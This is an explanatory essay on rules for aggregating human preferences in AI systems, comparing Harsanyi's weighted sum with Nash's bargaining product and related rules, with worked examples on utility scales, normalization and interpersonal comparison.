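# Weighted sum or Nash product: two rules for combining human values in an AI system

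## Why one person's utility cannot simply be added to another's

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that serves many people needs a rule for turning their conflicting preferences into one choice. Economists call this a problem of social choice, and they had worked on it for decades before anyone needed an answer for AI. Two of their rules have followers among people who write about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued for a weighted sum, which multiplies each person's utility by a weight, adds the results, and picks the option with the largest total. The mathematician John Nash had proposed a different rule in 1950, which picks the option with the largest product of everyone's gains, where a gain is whatever a person gets beyond what they would have had with no agreement. Both rules depend on utilities, and much of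 the dispute between them is about what a utility is and whether one person's can be compared with another's.

The need for a rule is clearest in the most ambitious proposals. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, to the extent that those improved wishes agree. Yudkowsky did not want to settle disagreement by majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. That seems reasonable, but it assumes that the strength of one person's wish can be compared with the strength of another's.

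Ordinary language models raise the same problem today. Developers show many people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and fit a single score that predicts the answers, then train the model to produce high-scoring responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when raters' preferences really differ, fitting that score combines those preferences, whether or not the developers think of it that way. Under idealized conditions, the score ranks responses by how often each beats a randomly drawn rival, which gives the same ranking as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

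### Building a utility function from lotteries

Suppose a person prefers outcome C to outcome B, and B to outcome A. That ordering doesn't show whether B is nearly as good as C or barely better than A. To find out, we can offer the person a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. They take the lottery when p is close to 1 and B when p is close to 0. At some value in between, say p = 0.7, they are indifferent between the two.

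Now set u(A) = 0 and u(C) = 1. The person finds B exactly as good as the lottery, so B gets the lottery's expected value:

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The same procedure places every other outcome on the scale. The result is a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions under which such a function exists. The person must be able to rank any two lotteries (completeness) and must rank them without going in circles (transitivity). There must be a balancing probability like the 0.7 above (continuity). Mixing the same third lottery into two options must not change which of them the person prefers (independence). *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) starts from a version of these conditions, illustrated with a Mr. Smith who faces an even chance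 of a new Buick or a new Cadillac.

The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If we set u(A) = 10 and u(C) = 30 instead, u(B) is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24. The new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 20, plus 10, and the ranking of lotteries stays the same. In general, if u represents a person's preferences, so does any affine transformation au + b, where a is positive and b is any number. Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) uses this freedom to give each person's best outcome the value 1 and the worst the value 0, a convenient but arbitrary choice.

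Some comparisons stay the same when the numbers change. B lies 70% of the way from A to C on both scales, so it makes sense to say that, for this person, the step from A to B is bigger than the step from B to C. Harsanyi (2008) stressed in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that such a claim has a direct meaning in behavior. Here it means that the person would rather have B for certain than an even chance of A or C.

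### Two people, two scales

Nothing in this procedure ties one person's scale to anyone else's. Kopec and Wang contrast utility with temperature in *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a set of teaching slides from Harvard. A known formula converts 68 °F to 20 °C, but no such formula converts a utility of 15 on one person's scale to a number on another's. People worked out the temperature conversion by putting two thermometers in the same bath of water. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained in 1957 that utility lacks any such "outside thing" for both people to measure.

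In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack can swap goods but have no money. Nash gave each good a utility for each man, added up a man's utilities when he had several goods, and noted that the utility scales were arbitrary.

| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
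| pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

An AI system that divides the goods to maximize total utility gives Bill the ball, box, pen, toy and knife, gives Jack the book, and can give the whip, bat and hat to either. Multiplying Jack's column by 20 leaves his preferences unchanged, including his preferences between lotteries. But every good then has a higher number in his column than in Bill's, so maximizing the total leaves Bill with nothing. The rule "maximize total utility" therefore tells the system how to divide the goods only after somebody adds an assumption about how the two columns relate.

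The rule "give everyone equal utility" also fails. Before any trade, Bill's goods are worth 12 to him and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack, so Jack seems to need help. Adding 10 to all of Jack's totals again leaves his preferences unchanged, but it puts him at 16, so Bill now seems to need help.

The two instructions fail for different reasons. A total depends on comparing gains between people, such as whether one option would do more for Jack than another would do for Bill. Adding a constant to Jack's scale doesn't affect which option has the highest total, because it changes every total by the same amount. Equality depends on comparing levels, such as whether Jack is worse off than Bill. Harsanyi noted that anyone who accepts utilities built from lotteries and can compare levels can also compare gains. Matching two levels on Jack's scale to two on Bill's fixes the conversion between the scales,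 much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Being able to compare gains is not enough to compare levels, so the weighted sum is somewhat less demanding than equality.

People who rate language models usually give less information about their preferences than Bill and Jack do, because they only pick the better of two responses. If 60 of 100 raters mildly prefer one response and the other 40 strongly prefer its rival, the tally is 60 to 40. It would be the same if the 60 had the strong preference and the 40 had the mild one. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that the same comparison data can come from two populations with different total welfare, unless the chance of picking a response rises linearly with the strength of preference. When they measure how much welfare a training method can lose, they assume that each rater's scores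 lie between 0 and 1, which provides the common scale.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tried to collect the missing preference strengths. They asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. Money helps to compare one prompt with another, so that correcting dangerous medical advice can count for more than correcting a spelling mistake. It is less reliable for comparing people, since a dollar matters less to a rich rater than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts spread. This puts the raters on one scale, but only by choosing to treat a person who cares intensely about everything and a person who hardly cares as equals. However, their target was the developer's preferences, not a combination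 of different people's values.

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) work out what a suitable "outside thing" would have to be. In their simplest case, there is some good such that t extra units of it always raise everyone's utility by t, however much they already have. A utility gain of 3 is then worth three more units of that good to everyone. They extend the idea from physical goods to more abstract changes in the state of society. They do not claim that people with equal gains on such a scale feel equally pleased. Often more than one unit would serve, and different units generally lead to different rankings of the options, so choosing a unit takes a further economic or ethical judgment.

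### Preference is not happiness

Utility, in the sense used so far, records only what someone would choose, which can differ from what makes them feel better. Someone may prefer to learn a painful truth, or want their grandchildren to prosper long after their own death, and getting what they want need not make them happier. A person with a broken leg is surely worse off than a person with a mild itch, but that judgement compares how the two people feel, so it does not show that their utilities can be compared.

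If happiness is a real state of a mind, it presumably comes in amounts, even if outsiders measure them badly. Ng (1997) argued that modern economists had moved too far toward preference and choice, and that happiness should be measured and compared between people. Ng's essay *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* proposes as a unit the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. But even Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, conceded that adding up different people's happiness is like adding 20 apples to 20 pears, as Binmore (2009) notes at the start of *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, quoted by Narens and Luce (1983), saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another.

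Harsanyi thought the doubters exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's utilities. If he could not use his ticket to a Mozart concert, he would ask which of his friends would enjoy it most, and he thought that question was meaningful. He supposed that a person's utility depends on their circumstances and on psychological traits that come from genes, upbringing and experience, through psychological laws that are the same for everybody. Nobody knows those laws well, so the comparisons will often be wrong, especially across cultures, but that does not make them meaningless. He admitted that some cases are hard, such as people devoted to a kind of abstract art that nobody else enjoys. His position is sensible, but it depends on enjoyment and satisfaction, which choices between lotteries do not reveal on their own. A designer who relies on it has to let the AI estimate what people feel,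 or would feel, as well as what they choose.

Such a designer has no settled view to rely on. Kopec and Wang contrast computer scientists who wrote in 2021 that the existence of comparable utilities is "rarely disputed" with an economist who wrote in 2022 that comparing them is "scientifically impossible".

### The two rules on one picture

A graph can show Bill and Jack's possible trades, with Bill's gain in utility on the horizontal axis and Jack's on the vertical axis. Each trade is a point, and lotteries between trades fill in the space between the points to form a solid polygon. This polygon is the feasible set, which contains every combination of utilities that the available options, and lotteries over them, can give the people concerned. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities they get if they reach no agreement. Bill and Jack would then keep their own goods and gain nothing,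 so their disagreement point is the origin.

If Bill swaps his book for Jack's pen, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. On the graph, it is a move up, to the right, or both. No such improvement is possible from the polygon's upper right edge, where one man can gain only if the other loses, so a rule is needed to choose among the points on that edge.

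For n people, write uᵢ(x) for person i's utility from option x, wᵢ for that person's weight and dᵢ for their utility at the disagreement point. The weighted sum chooses the x that maximizes

w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

and the Nash product chooses, among options that leave nobody below the disagreement point, the x that maximizes

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)

Harsanyi derived his formula from the expected utility axioms plus a condition of respect for unanimous preferences, and Nash derived his from a short list of conditions on a fair bargain. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists the two-person, equal-weight versions of both formulas for AI systems bargaining over a joint policy. The disagreement point is much less obvious for an AI that serves a whole population than for two men with a box of goods. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals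 the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use a weighted sum and measure each person's welfare relative to what a model choosing at random would give them, which is one candidate for the disagreement point.

With Nash's numbers, the two rules differ on whether Bill should give Jack the ball. With equal weights, the largest total gain is 18. Several trades reach it, and the one that gives Jack the most has Bill gaining 14 and Jack 4. If Bill also gives up the ball, he loses 2 and Jack gains 1. The total drops to 17, but the product rises from 14 × 4 = 56 to 12 × 5 = 60, so the Nash product rule includes the ball. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by 20 multiplies every product by 20, which doesn't change that choice. The weighted sum stays the same only if someone cuts Jack's weight to a twentieth of what it was.

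## Harsanyi's theorem and the choice of weights

Anyone who uses a weighted sum has to defend both the adding and the weights. Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 defends the adding. It concerns a ranking of lotteries that an AI system, a government or an impartial observer might use on behalf of n people, here called the combined ranking, and it makes three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms.
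- The combined ranking satisfies them too.
- Whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the combined ranking is also indifferent.

Each person then has a utility function uᵢ, and the combined ranking has one of its own, u₀. Harsanyi proved that there must be weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant c such that, for every option x,

u₀(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

The constant makes no difference to the choice. None of the three assumptions mentions adding anything up.

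### Why it has to be a sum

With two people, the proof can be shown on the graph from the previous section, where each option is a point. If two options fall on the same point, both people are indifferent between them, so by the third assumption the combined ranking must also rank them equally. The combined utility u₀ therefore depends only on an option's position on the graph.

If a lottery gives option P with probability t and option Q otherwise, each person's expected utility lies a fraction t of the way from their utility for Q to their utility for P. The lottery is therefore a point on the straight line between Q and P. The combined ranking also satisfies the expected utility axioms, so its utility for the lottery must lie the same fraction of the way from u₀(Q) to u₀(P). This means u₀ changes at a steady rate along every straight line.

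If we draw u₀ as a height above the graph, only a flat surface, possibly tilted, has that property. Its height is a constant, plus a fixed amount for each step to the right, plus another fixed amount for each step up the graph. These two amounts are the surface's slopes, and they are the weights. With more people there are more axes, but the argument is the same.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to illustrate the argument. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get a coconut. In another, a coin toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like, while the other gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so the combined ranking must rank the two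 lotteries equally. If the outcome in which both get a coconut counts as 0, pleasing both people is worth as much as pleasing Ann alone plus pleasing Bob alone.

Someone who dislikes inequality may prefer the first lottery, because it never leaves one person with a treat and the other with a coconut. Anyone with that preference has to reject the third assumption. Others reject the second assumption because they doubt that a group's ranking should satisfy the independence axiom.

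The three assumptions don't require the weights to be positive. A system that tried to make everyone as miserable as possible could satisfy all three, with a weight of −1 for each person. To exclude such a system, Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, use a stronger condition called Strong Pareto, which requires the combined ranking to rank every Pareto improvement as better.

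They also assume that for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. The combined ranking must then order those two lotteries as that person does, so everyone's weight is positive, and only one set of weights fits. Without this assumption, several sets may fit. For example, if Bill and Jack had identical utility functions, weights of 2 and 2 would give the same ranking as 3 and 1, or even 5 and −1.

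The theorem places no further limits on the weights, so a weight of a million for Bill and one for Jack satisfies every condition. Requiring equal weights does not help, because a weight means nothing until someone has chosen the unit of the utility it multiplies, as multiplying Jack's numbers by 20 showed.

### Putting everyone on one scale

The usual remedy is normalization, which fixes the scale of each person's utility function before the functions are added. Range normalization gives each person's worst option the value 0 and best option the value 1. Adding the results with equal weights is called relative utilitarianism.

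Bill and Jack each do worst by getting none of the nine goods and best by getting all of them, which is worth 34 to Bill and 16 to Jack. So we divide Bill's numbers by 34 and Jack's by 16, and give each good to the man with the larger result. The ball is worth 2/34, or 0.059, to Bill and 1/16, or 0.063, to Jack, so Jack gets it by a small margin. Bill ends up with the box, pen, toy and knife, and Jack with everything else. The Nash product gives the same division here, though the two rules can differ.

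Karni and Weymark derive relative utilitarianism by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. It requires the combined ranking to be indifferent between p and q when only two people care about the choice, they disagree, and their preferences are equally strong. If each preference has strength d, then w₁d = w₂d, so the two weights are equal. The same argument works for every pair of people. The axiom, which sounds like plain fairness, leads to relative utilitarianism only because Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference on the 0–1 scale. They acknowledge that choosing this scale is a moral judgement. It treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't.

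That judgement looks worst when there are few options. With only two, everybody gives one of them 1 and the other 0, so adding the numbers is the same as taking a majority vote. Someone who would lose a leg counts for no more than someone who would lose a parking space. Yudkowsky's strong minority preference, which was supposed to be able to outweigh a weak majority, gets no extra weight.

The obvious repair is to fix each person's scale over a much wider set of outcomes than the decision at hand, but this can reduce a person's influence because they care about something nobody can change. Suppose Bill's friend Sam shares all of Bill's preferences about life on Earth and also cares, nine times as much, whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd. If the scale covers every conceivable outcome, Sam's range is ten times Bill's, so after normalization his preferences about life on Earth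 count for a tenth as much as Bill's.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, defines the scale over the policies that the decision-maker can follow. The post is about weighing rival moral theories, but the mathematics is the same. No available policy affects the number of stars, so Sam's obsession doesn't affect the scale and he counts as much as Bill. This seems better, though Sam's say over life on Earth would collapse once the system could count the stars and destroy one. A commenter on the post suggested making a dollar worth the same on every scale instead. That also works for Sam, since his money can't change the number of stars, but it gives an enormous weight to anyone who has almost no use for money.

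Range normalization also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing an unchosen option leave the choice unchanged. Suppose a dealer offers to trade a bicycle, worth 20 to Jack and nothing to Bill, for all nine goods. Jack's best option is now worth 20 instead of 16, so the ball is worth only 1/20, or 0.05, to him on the normalized scale, and it goes back to Bill. The trade is not chosen, because its normalized total is 1, against about 1.26 for the chosen division. Yet if the dealer withdraws the offer, Jack gets the ball back.

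Variance normalization, which Cotton-Barratt has defended, uses the whole spread of a person's utilities instead of the two extremes. It divides each utility function by its standard deviation across the options, which gives every function a variance of 1. This requires a probability for each option, and the simplest choice is to make them equal. Across the 512 ways of dividing the nine goods, the standard deviation is about 6.9 for Bill and 3 for Jack. The rule gives the same division as before.

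One extra option barely changes a standard deviation, so under this rule Jack still gets the ball after the dealer's offer. Two dozen identical offers would make him lose it, even though the last 23 only duplicate the first. Duplicates don't affect range normalization, because they don't change the best and worst options.

The main argument for variance normalization concerns lying. Jack gains nothing under either rule by multiplying all his numbers by 20, but he can gain by distorting their proportions. If he knows Bill's normalized values, he can report values slightly above Bill's for every good except the pen, and below Bill's for the pen. He then gets eight of the nine goods. Bill gets only the pen, which is worth 10 to him, less than the 12 his original goods were worth.

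If Jack doesn't know Bill's values, range and variance normalization give him different incentives. Suppose each extra unit of reported value raises his chance of getting a good by the same amount. Under range normalization, his reported values must add up to a fixed total, so he does best to put value on the book, his favorite, until he is sure of getting it. Under variance normalization, the squares of his reported values must add up to a fixed total. Doubling a value uses up four times as much of that total, so his best report is proportional to his true values. This fits *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that variance normalization resists distortion, in certain circumstances, when the liar does not know the other utilities.

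The same post raises a worry about variance normalization that seems more serious for an AI system than duplicate offers. Suppose Bill cares only about what the system does on wet days and Jack only about what it does on dry days. On half of the dry days the forms are in blue ink, and on the other half they are in black. Nobody cares about the ink, but once someone notices it, a complete plan can specify a different action for each color. A plan chosen at random picks the two actions independently, so good and bad results for Jack tend to average out. With two possible actions, his standard deviation falls by a factor of √2. Variance normalization divides by the standard deviation, so Jack gets about 41% more weight. A designer would therefore have to decide which irrelevant details to leave out before knowing how much weight anyone gets.

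Range normalization passes this test. It does best overall among the five scales the post compares, but with all five, removing an option can change the choice, and lying can be advantageous. The post's author still prefers a different scale, which runs from the average result of a random policy to the best possible result. That scale does not depend directly on the worst outcome, and the author thinks a scale that does may invite extortion.

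### Is it a sum of welfare?

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the total of everyone's well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that it does not, and John Weymark later made the objection precise. Utilities built from lotteries represent a person's preferences, but so does any other set of numbers that puts the lotteries in the same order. The lottery-based numbers are convenient because we can calculate with expected values, but this does not show that they measure how well off anyone is.

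Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a case in which utility is the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has none, the sum is about 3.2. Harsanyi's formula therefore ranks the equal outcome higher, although total well-being is 10 in both. This is prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

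They agree with Sen that the theorem needs a further premise to support utilitarianism, but they think it is important even without one, because it links attitudes toward inequality with attitudes toward risk. With square-root utilities, 5 units of well-being for certain is better for a person than an even chance of 10 or nothing. For the same reason, the combined ranking places 5 units for each of two people above 10 for one and nothing for the other. So the combined ranking should favor the worse off if people are right to be cautious with their own well-being, and should maximize total well-being if they should be neutral about such risks. The missing premise is that they should be neutral, which isn't obviously true, since it implies that an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it is as good as keeping what one has.

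The philosopher Hilary Greaves questions the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She imagines workers storing cubic packages. One worker asks whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until someone decides whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Greaves suggests that "well-being" was similarly ambiguous before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better, but nothing settled what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another. Harsanyi's lotteries provide one reasonable meaning, and his conclusion follows if we adopt it.

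Greaves looks for rival meanings of the word and finds few. One would measure the difference between two states by the number of distinguishable levels of happiness between them, but there is no particular reason to think that this number reflects how much an improvement matters. Her conclusion about the word is tentative, and she accepts that Harsanyi established only a weighted sum, with the weights still to be chosen.

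Readers who agree with Ng that happiness comes in real amounts can still accept Sen's objection, because lottery-based utility might fail to measure those amounts. The objection matters less to a designer who wants an AI system to satisfy preferences. If the system meets Harsanyi's conditions, it will rank options by a weighted sum of lottery-based utilities, whether or not that sum counts as welfare.

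### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem uses lotteries with stated probabilities that everybody accepts. Real people disagree about what will happen, and when they do, respecting their unanimous preferences can have strange results.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red one and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. Under a policy that gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy to an even split, which would give them 20 each.

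The owners agree on this policy only because they disagree about the probability that the cake is red. Economists call such agreement spurious unanimity. For any single probability p that the cake is red, the policy's total expected utility is 30p + 30(1 − p) = 30, while sharing gives 40. One response is to let the system estimate the probabilities itself and apply fixed weights to people's utilities. In support, Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's argument that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference. With equal weights, the robot would then overrule both owners and cut the cake in half.

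Critch worked out what follows if we take the unanimity at face value. Suppose two people choose a policy for a machine in advance, and each judges it by their own beliefs. Among the policies they could choose, consider those that leave no room for a Pareto improvement. Each of these maximizes a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities, with weights fixed at the start. But once the machine has made some observations o, following the policy means choosing the action that maximizes

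w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o]

Here P₁(o) is the probability of those observations under the first person's beliefs, given the machine's actions so far, and E₁[U₁ | o] is the utility this person would now expect. In effect, each person's weight is multiplied by how well their beliefs predicted the machine's observations.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while sharing scores 10, so she gets all of it. A robot that kept its weights fixed after seeing the cake could not follow this policy, because its choice would not depend on the color. If the two people have the same beliefs, both weights shrink by the same factor, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

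In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare the shift to settling a bet. If two people bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, his birth year determines who gets the money, even though it affects none of their other decisions.

The shifts in weight can become extreme. If ten cakes in a row turned out red and neither person's forecasts changed, Alice's weight would be 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) times Bob's. Bob accepted those terms when he expected to benefit, but a public AI system that worked this way would give the least say to the people with the worst information. The result also assumes that each person already knows what the other believes and still disagrees, which may be true of two governments negotiating over a joint system but hardly describes millions of users who have never heard each other's reasons.

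Critch lists further gaps. People might misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how much a decision affects them. A policy that serves Alice alone also meets the condition, since any change that helped Bob would make her worse off. The weights also don't reflect what each side could get by walking away. If a policy gives one government less than it expects from building its own machine, that government has no reason to agree to it.

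## The Nash product and its rivals

Nash's rule starts from what each person could get by walking away. Nash wanted to know how much two rational people should expect to gain from a chance to bargain, and he answered by listing conditions that a fair bargain should meet. Textbooks usually give four:

- Affine invariance: replacing a person's utility function with an affine transformation of it doesn't change which option the rule picks.
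- Pareto optimality: no available option is better for both people than the one the rule picks.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two people would leave the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged, both get the same gain.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, which range normalization violates: removing unchosen options leaves the choice unchanged.

Nash numbered only the last three conditions, because he had already assumed the first by treating each person's scale as arbitrary. He interpreted symmetry as equal bargaining skill. He defended the fourth condition by arguing that if two people consider a bargain fair, they should be willing to rule out some of the other bargains in advance, and doing so should not change their minds.

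Only one rule meets all four conditions. To see why, set both people's disagreement utilities to zero and find the point in the feasible set with the largest product of gains. Then rescale both utility functions so that this point becomes (1, 1), which affine invariance permits. No point in the set can now have gains that add up to more than 2. Suppose some point (a, b) did. A lottery that gives (a, b) with a small probability t, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have the product

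(1 + t(a − 1)) × (1 + t(b − 1)) = 1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1)

When t is small enough, the last term hardly matters and the product is above 1, which contradicts the premise that 1 is the largest product.

The whole feasible set therefore lies on or below the line where the two gains add up to 2. Nash drew a large square around the set, symmetric in the two gains and with one side on that line. If every point in the square were available, symmetry would require equal gains and Pareto optimality would require a point on the line, so the choice would have to be (1, 1). Removing the points outside the feasible set leaves (1, 1) available, so by the fourth condition it is still the choice.

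### Ten hours, four rules

Suppose an AI system has 10 hours of work to divide between Ana and Ben. Each hour is worth 1 unit of utility to Ana and 0.2 to Ben, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

Maximizing the unweighted sum gives Ana all 10 hours, because every hour adds more to her utility than to Ben's. If Ana gets h hours, the Nash product is h × 0.2(10 − h), which is largest when h is 5. The egalitarian rule makes the smallest gain as large as possible, so Ana gets 1.67 hours and Ben gets 8.33, and each gains 1.67. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain. That is 10 for Ana and 2 for Ben, so each gets 5 hours and half of their largest possible gain.

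Multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 changes two of the four answers.

| Rule | Hours for Ana and Ben | After multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 | What the rule needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unweighted sum | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | a common unit |
| Egalitarian | 1.67 and 8.33 | 6.67 and 3.33 | a common unit and a common zero |
| Nash product | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | a zero for each person |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | a zero for each person |

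The disagreement point sets the zero from which each person's gain is measured. If Ben could get 4 hours without any agreement, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would split the other 6 equally, leaving Ana with 3 hours and Ben with 7. The egalitarian rule would give Ana 1 hour and Ben 9. The sum doesn't depend on the zero, so it would still give Ana everything, though Ben would have no reason to accept.

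A person with very large utilities can dominate a sum, which philosophers call the problem of the utility monster. The egalitarian rule has the opposite problem of favoring people with very small utilities. If an hour were worth only 0.001 to Ben, he would get 9.99 of the 10 hours.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules avoid both problems, but affine invariance means only that their results stay the same when a utility scale is stretched or shifted. Bending the scale can still change them. Suppose Ben is cautious about risk, and his utility is the square root of the hours he gets. Nash's rule now gives him only 3.33 hours, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives him 3.82. It is hard to see why Ben should lose more than an hour and a half under Nash's rule for being cautious. He would lose just as much if he were not cautious but the AI system had estimated his utilities on a scale bent in the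 same way.

In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Murthy and colleagues consider such unknown distortions a real possibility when AI systems deal with humans. They propose a mediator that learns only the direction in which each party would most like to move the current proposal, not how strongly. Distorting a party's scale doesn't change that direction, so it doesn't change the result.

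### What happens when the options improve

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules agree in the ten-hour example, but they differ in this one. One dollar lies on Ana's path and another on Ben's. Ben will also walk past Ana's dollar later, and can take it if she leaves it. Ana can therefore get at most $1 and Ben at most $2, and together they can get at most $2. Each person's utility is the number of dollars they get, and the disagreement point is zero.

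If Ana and Ben are dividing $2 and Ana can get at most $1, Nash's rule gives them $1 each. It would give the same split without the limit on Ana's share. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Ana $0.67 and Ben $1.33, because the most Ben could get is twice the most Ana could get.

Ana would have to give up part of a dollar that she could have picked up herself, which seems absurd, mostly because the disagreement point is badly chosen. Each of them can take a dollar without asking anyone, so a sensible disagreement point is $1 each, and with that starting point both rules leave each of them with $1.

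There is a better case for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Suppose that Ana and Ben have three options, with gains of 100 for Ana and 0 for Ben, 0 for Ana and 100 for Ben, or 75 for each. Both rules choose the third. Then a fourth option appears that gives Ana 100 and Ben 70. For any given gain to Ana, Ben can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet Nash's rule switches to the new option, so Ben drops from 75 to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both of them about 76.9 through a lottery between the new option and Ben's favorite.

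Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that their rule is the only one for two people that satisfies four axioms. They replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity axiom. Under this axiom, Ben must not end up with less when the feasible set changes so that the most Ana could gain stays the same and the most Ben could get alongside any given gain for Ana does not fall.

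Extra options can still hurt someone under a rule that satisfies the axiom. If Ben could not reach Ana's dollar, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give them $1 each even from a disagreement point of zero. Once he can reach it, Ana's share falls to $0.67. The axiom allows this because the most Ben could get has gone up.

The egalitarian rule does better on this point. If it gives two people equal gains, adding options can never leave either of them with less, since the smallest gain cannot fall. But the rule requires a common unit for comparing their gains. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, concludes more generally that some attractive combinations of axioms lead to rules that need interpersonal comparisons, so a designer who refuses to make any cannot use those rules.

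The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule runs into another difficulty when there are more than two people. Suppose a system can help either Ana or Ben but not both, and helping either one also gives Cara everything she wants. If the system helps Ana with probability p and Ben with probability q, Cara benefits with probability p + q. These three probabilities are equal only if all of them are zero, so giving everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain means helping nobody. Under Nash's rule, the system tosses a fair coin to choose between Ana and Ben, and Cara benefits either way. A designer could repair the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule by maximizing the smallest fraction without requiring the fractions to be equal.

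### How a zero gets around Sen's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options meets four mild conditions. The method must produce a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are. It must rank x above y if everyone does, and it must not simply copy one person's ranking. Its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. This last condition has the same name as Nash's, independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it concerns the ranking of a pair, while Nash's concerns the choice from a set.

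Utilities built from lotteries contain more information than rankings, but Sen showed in 1970 that they don't help if one person's utilities can't be compared with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes several solutions, each of which adds some comparison between people. Comparing their gains in utility allows a sum, and comparing their levels of utility allows a rule that favors the worst off.

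Sen's result holds because an affine transformation lets us choose both a multiplier and a constant. If Ana's utilities for x and y are 6 and 2, those two choices are enough to turn them into any other pair of numbers in the same order, such as 1,000 and 999. Taken on their own, the two utilities therefore show only which option Ana prefers, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

A disagreement point fixes the zero of each person's utility scale, leaving only the unit free. Ana's utilities can then be multiplied by a positive constant but not shifted, so x gives her three times the gain that y does on every permitted scale. If Ben gains 1 from x and 2 from y, his gain from x is half his gain from y. The Nash product for x is therefore 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 times the product for y, whatever units Ana and Ben use.

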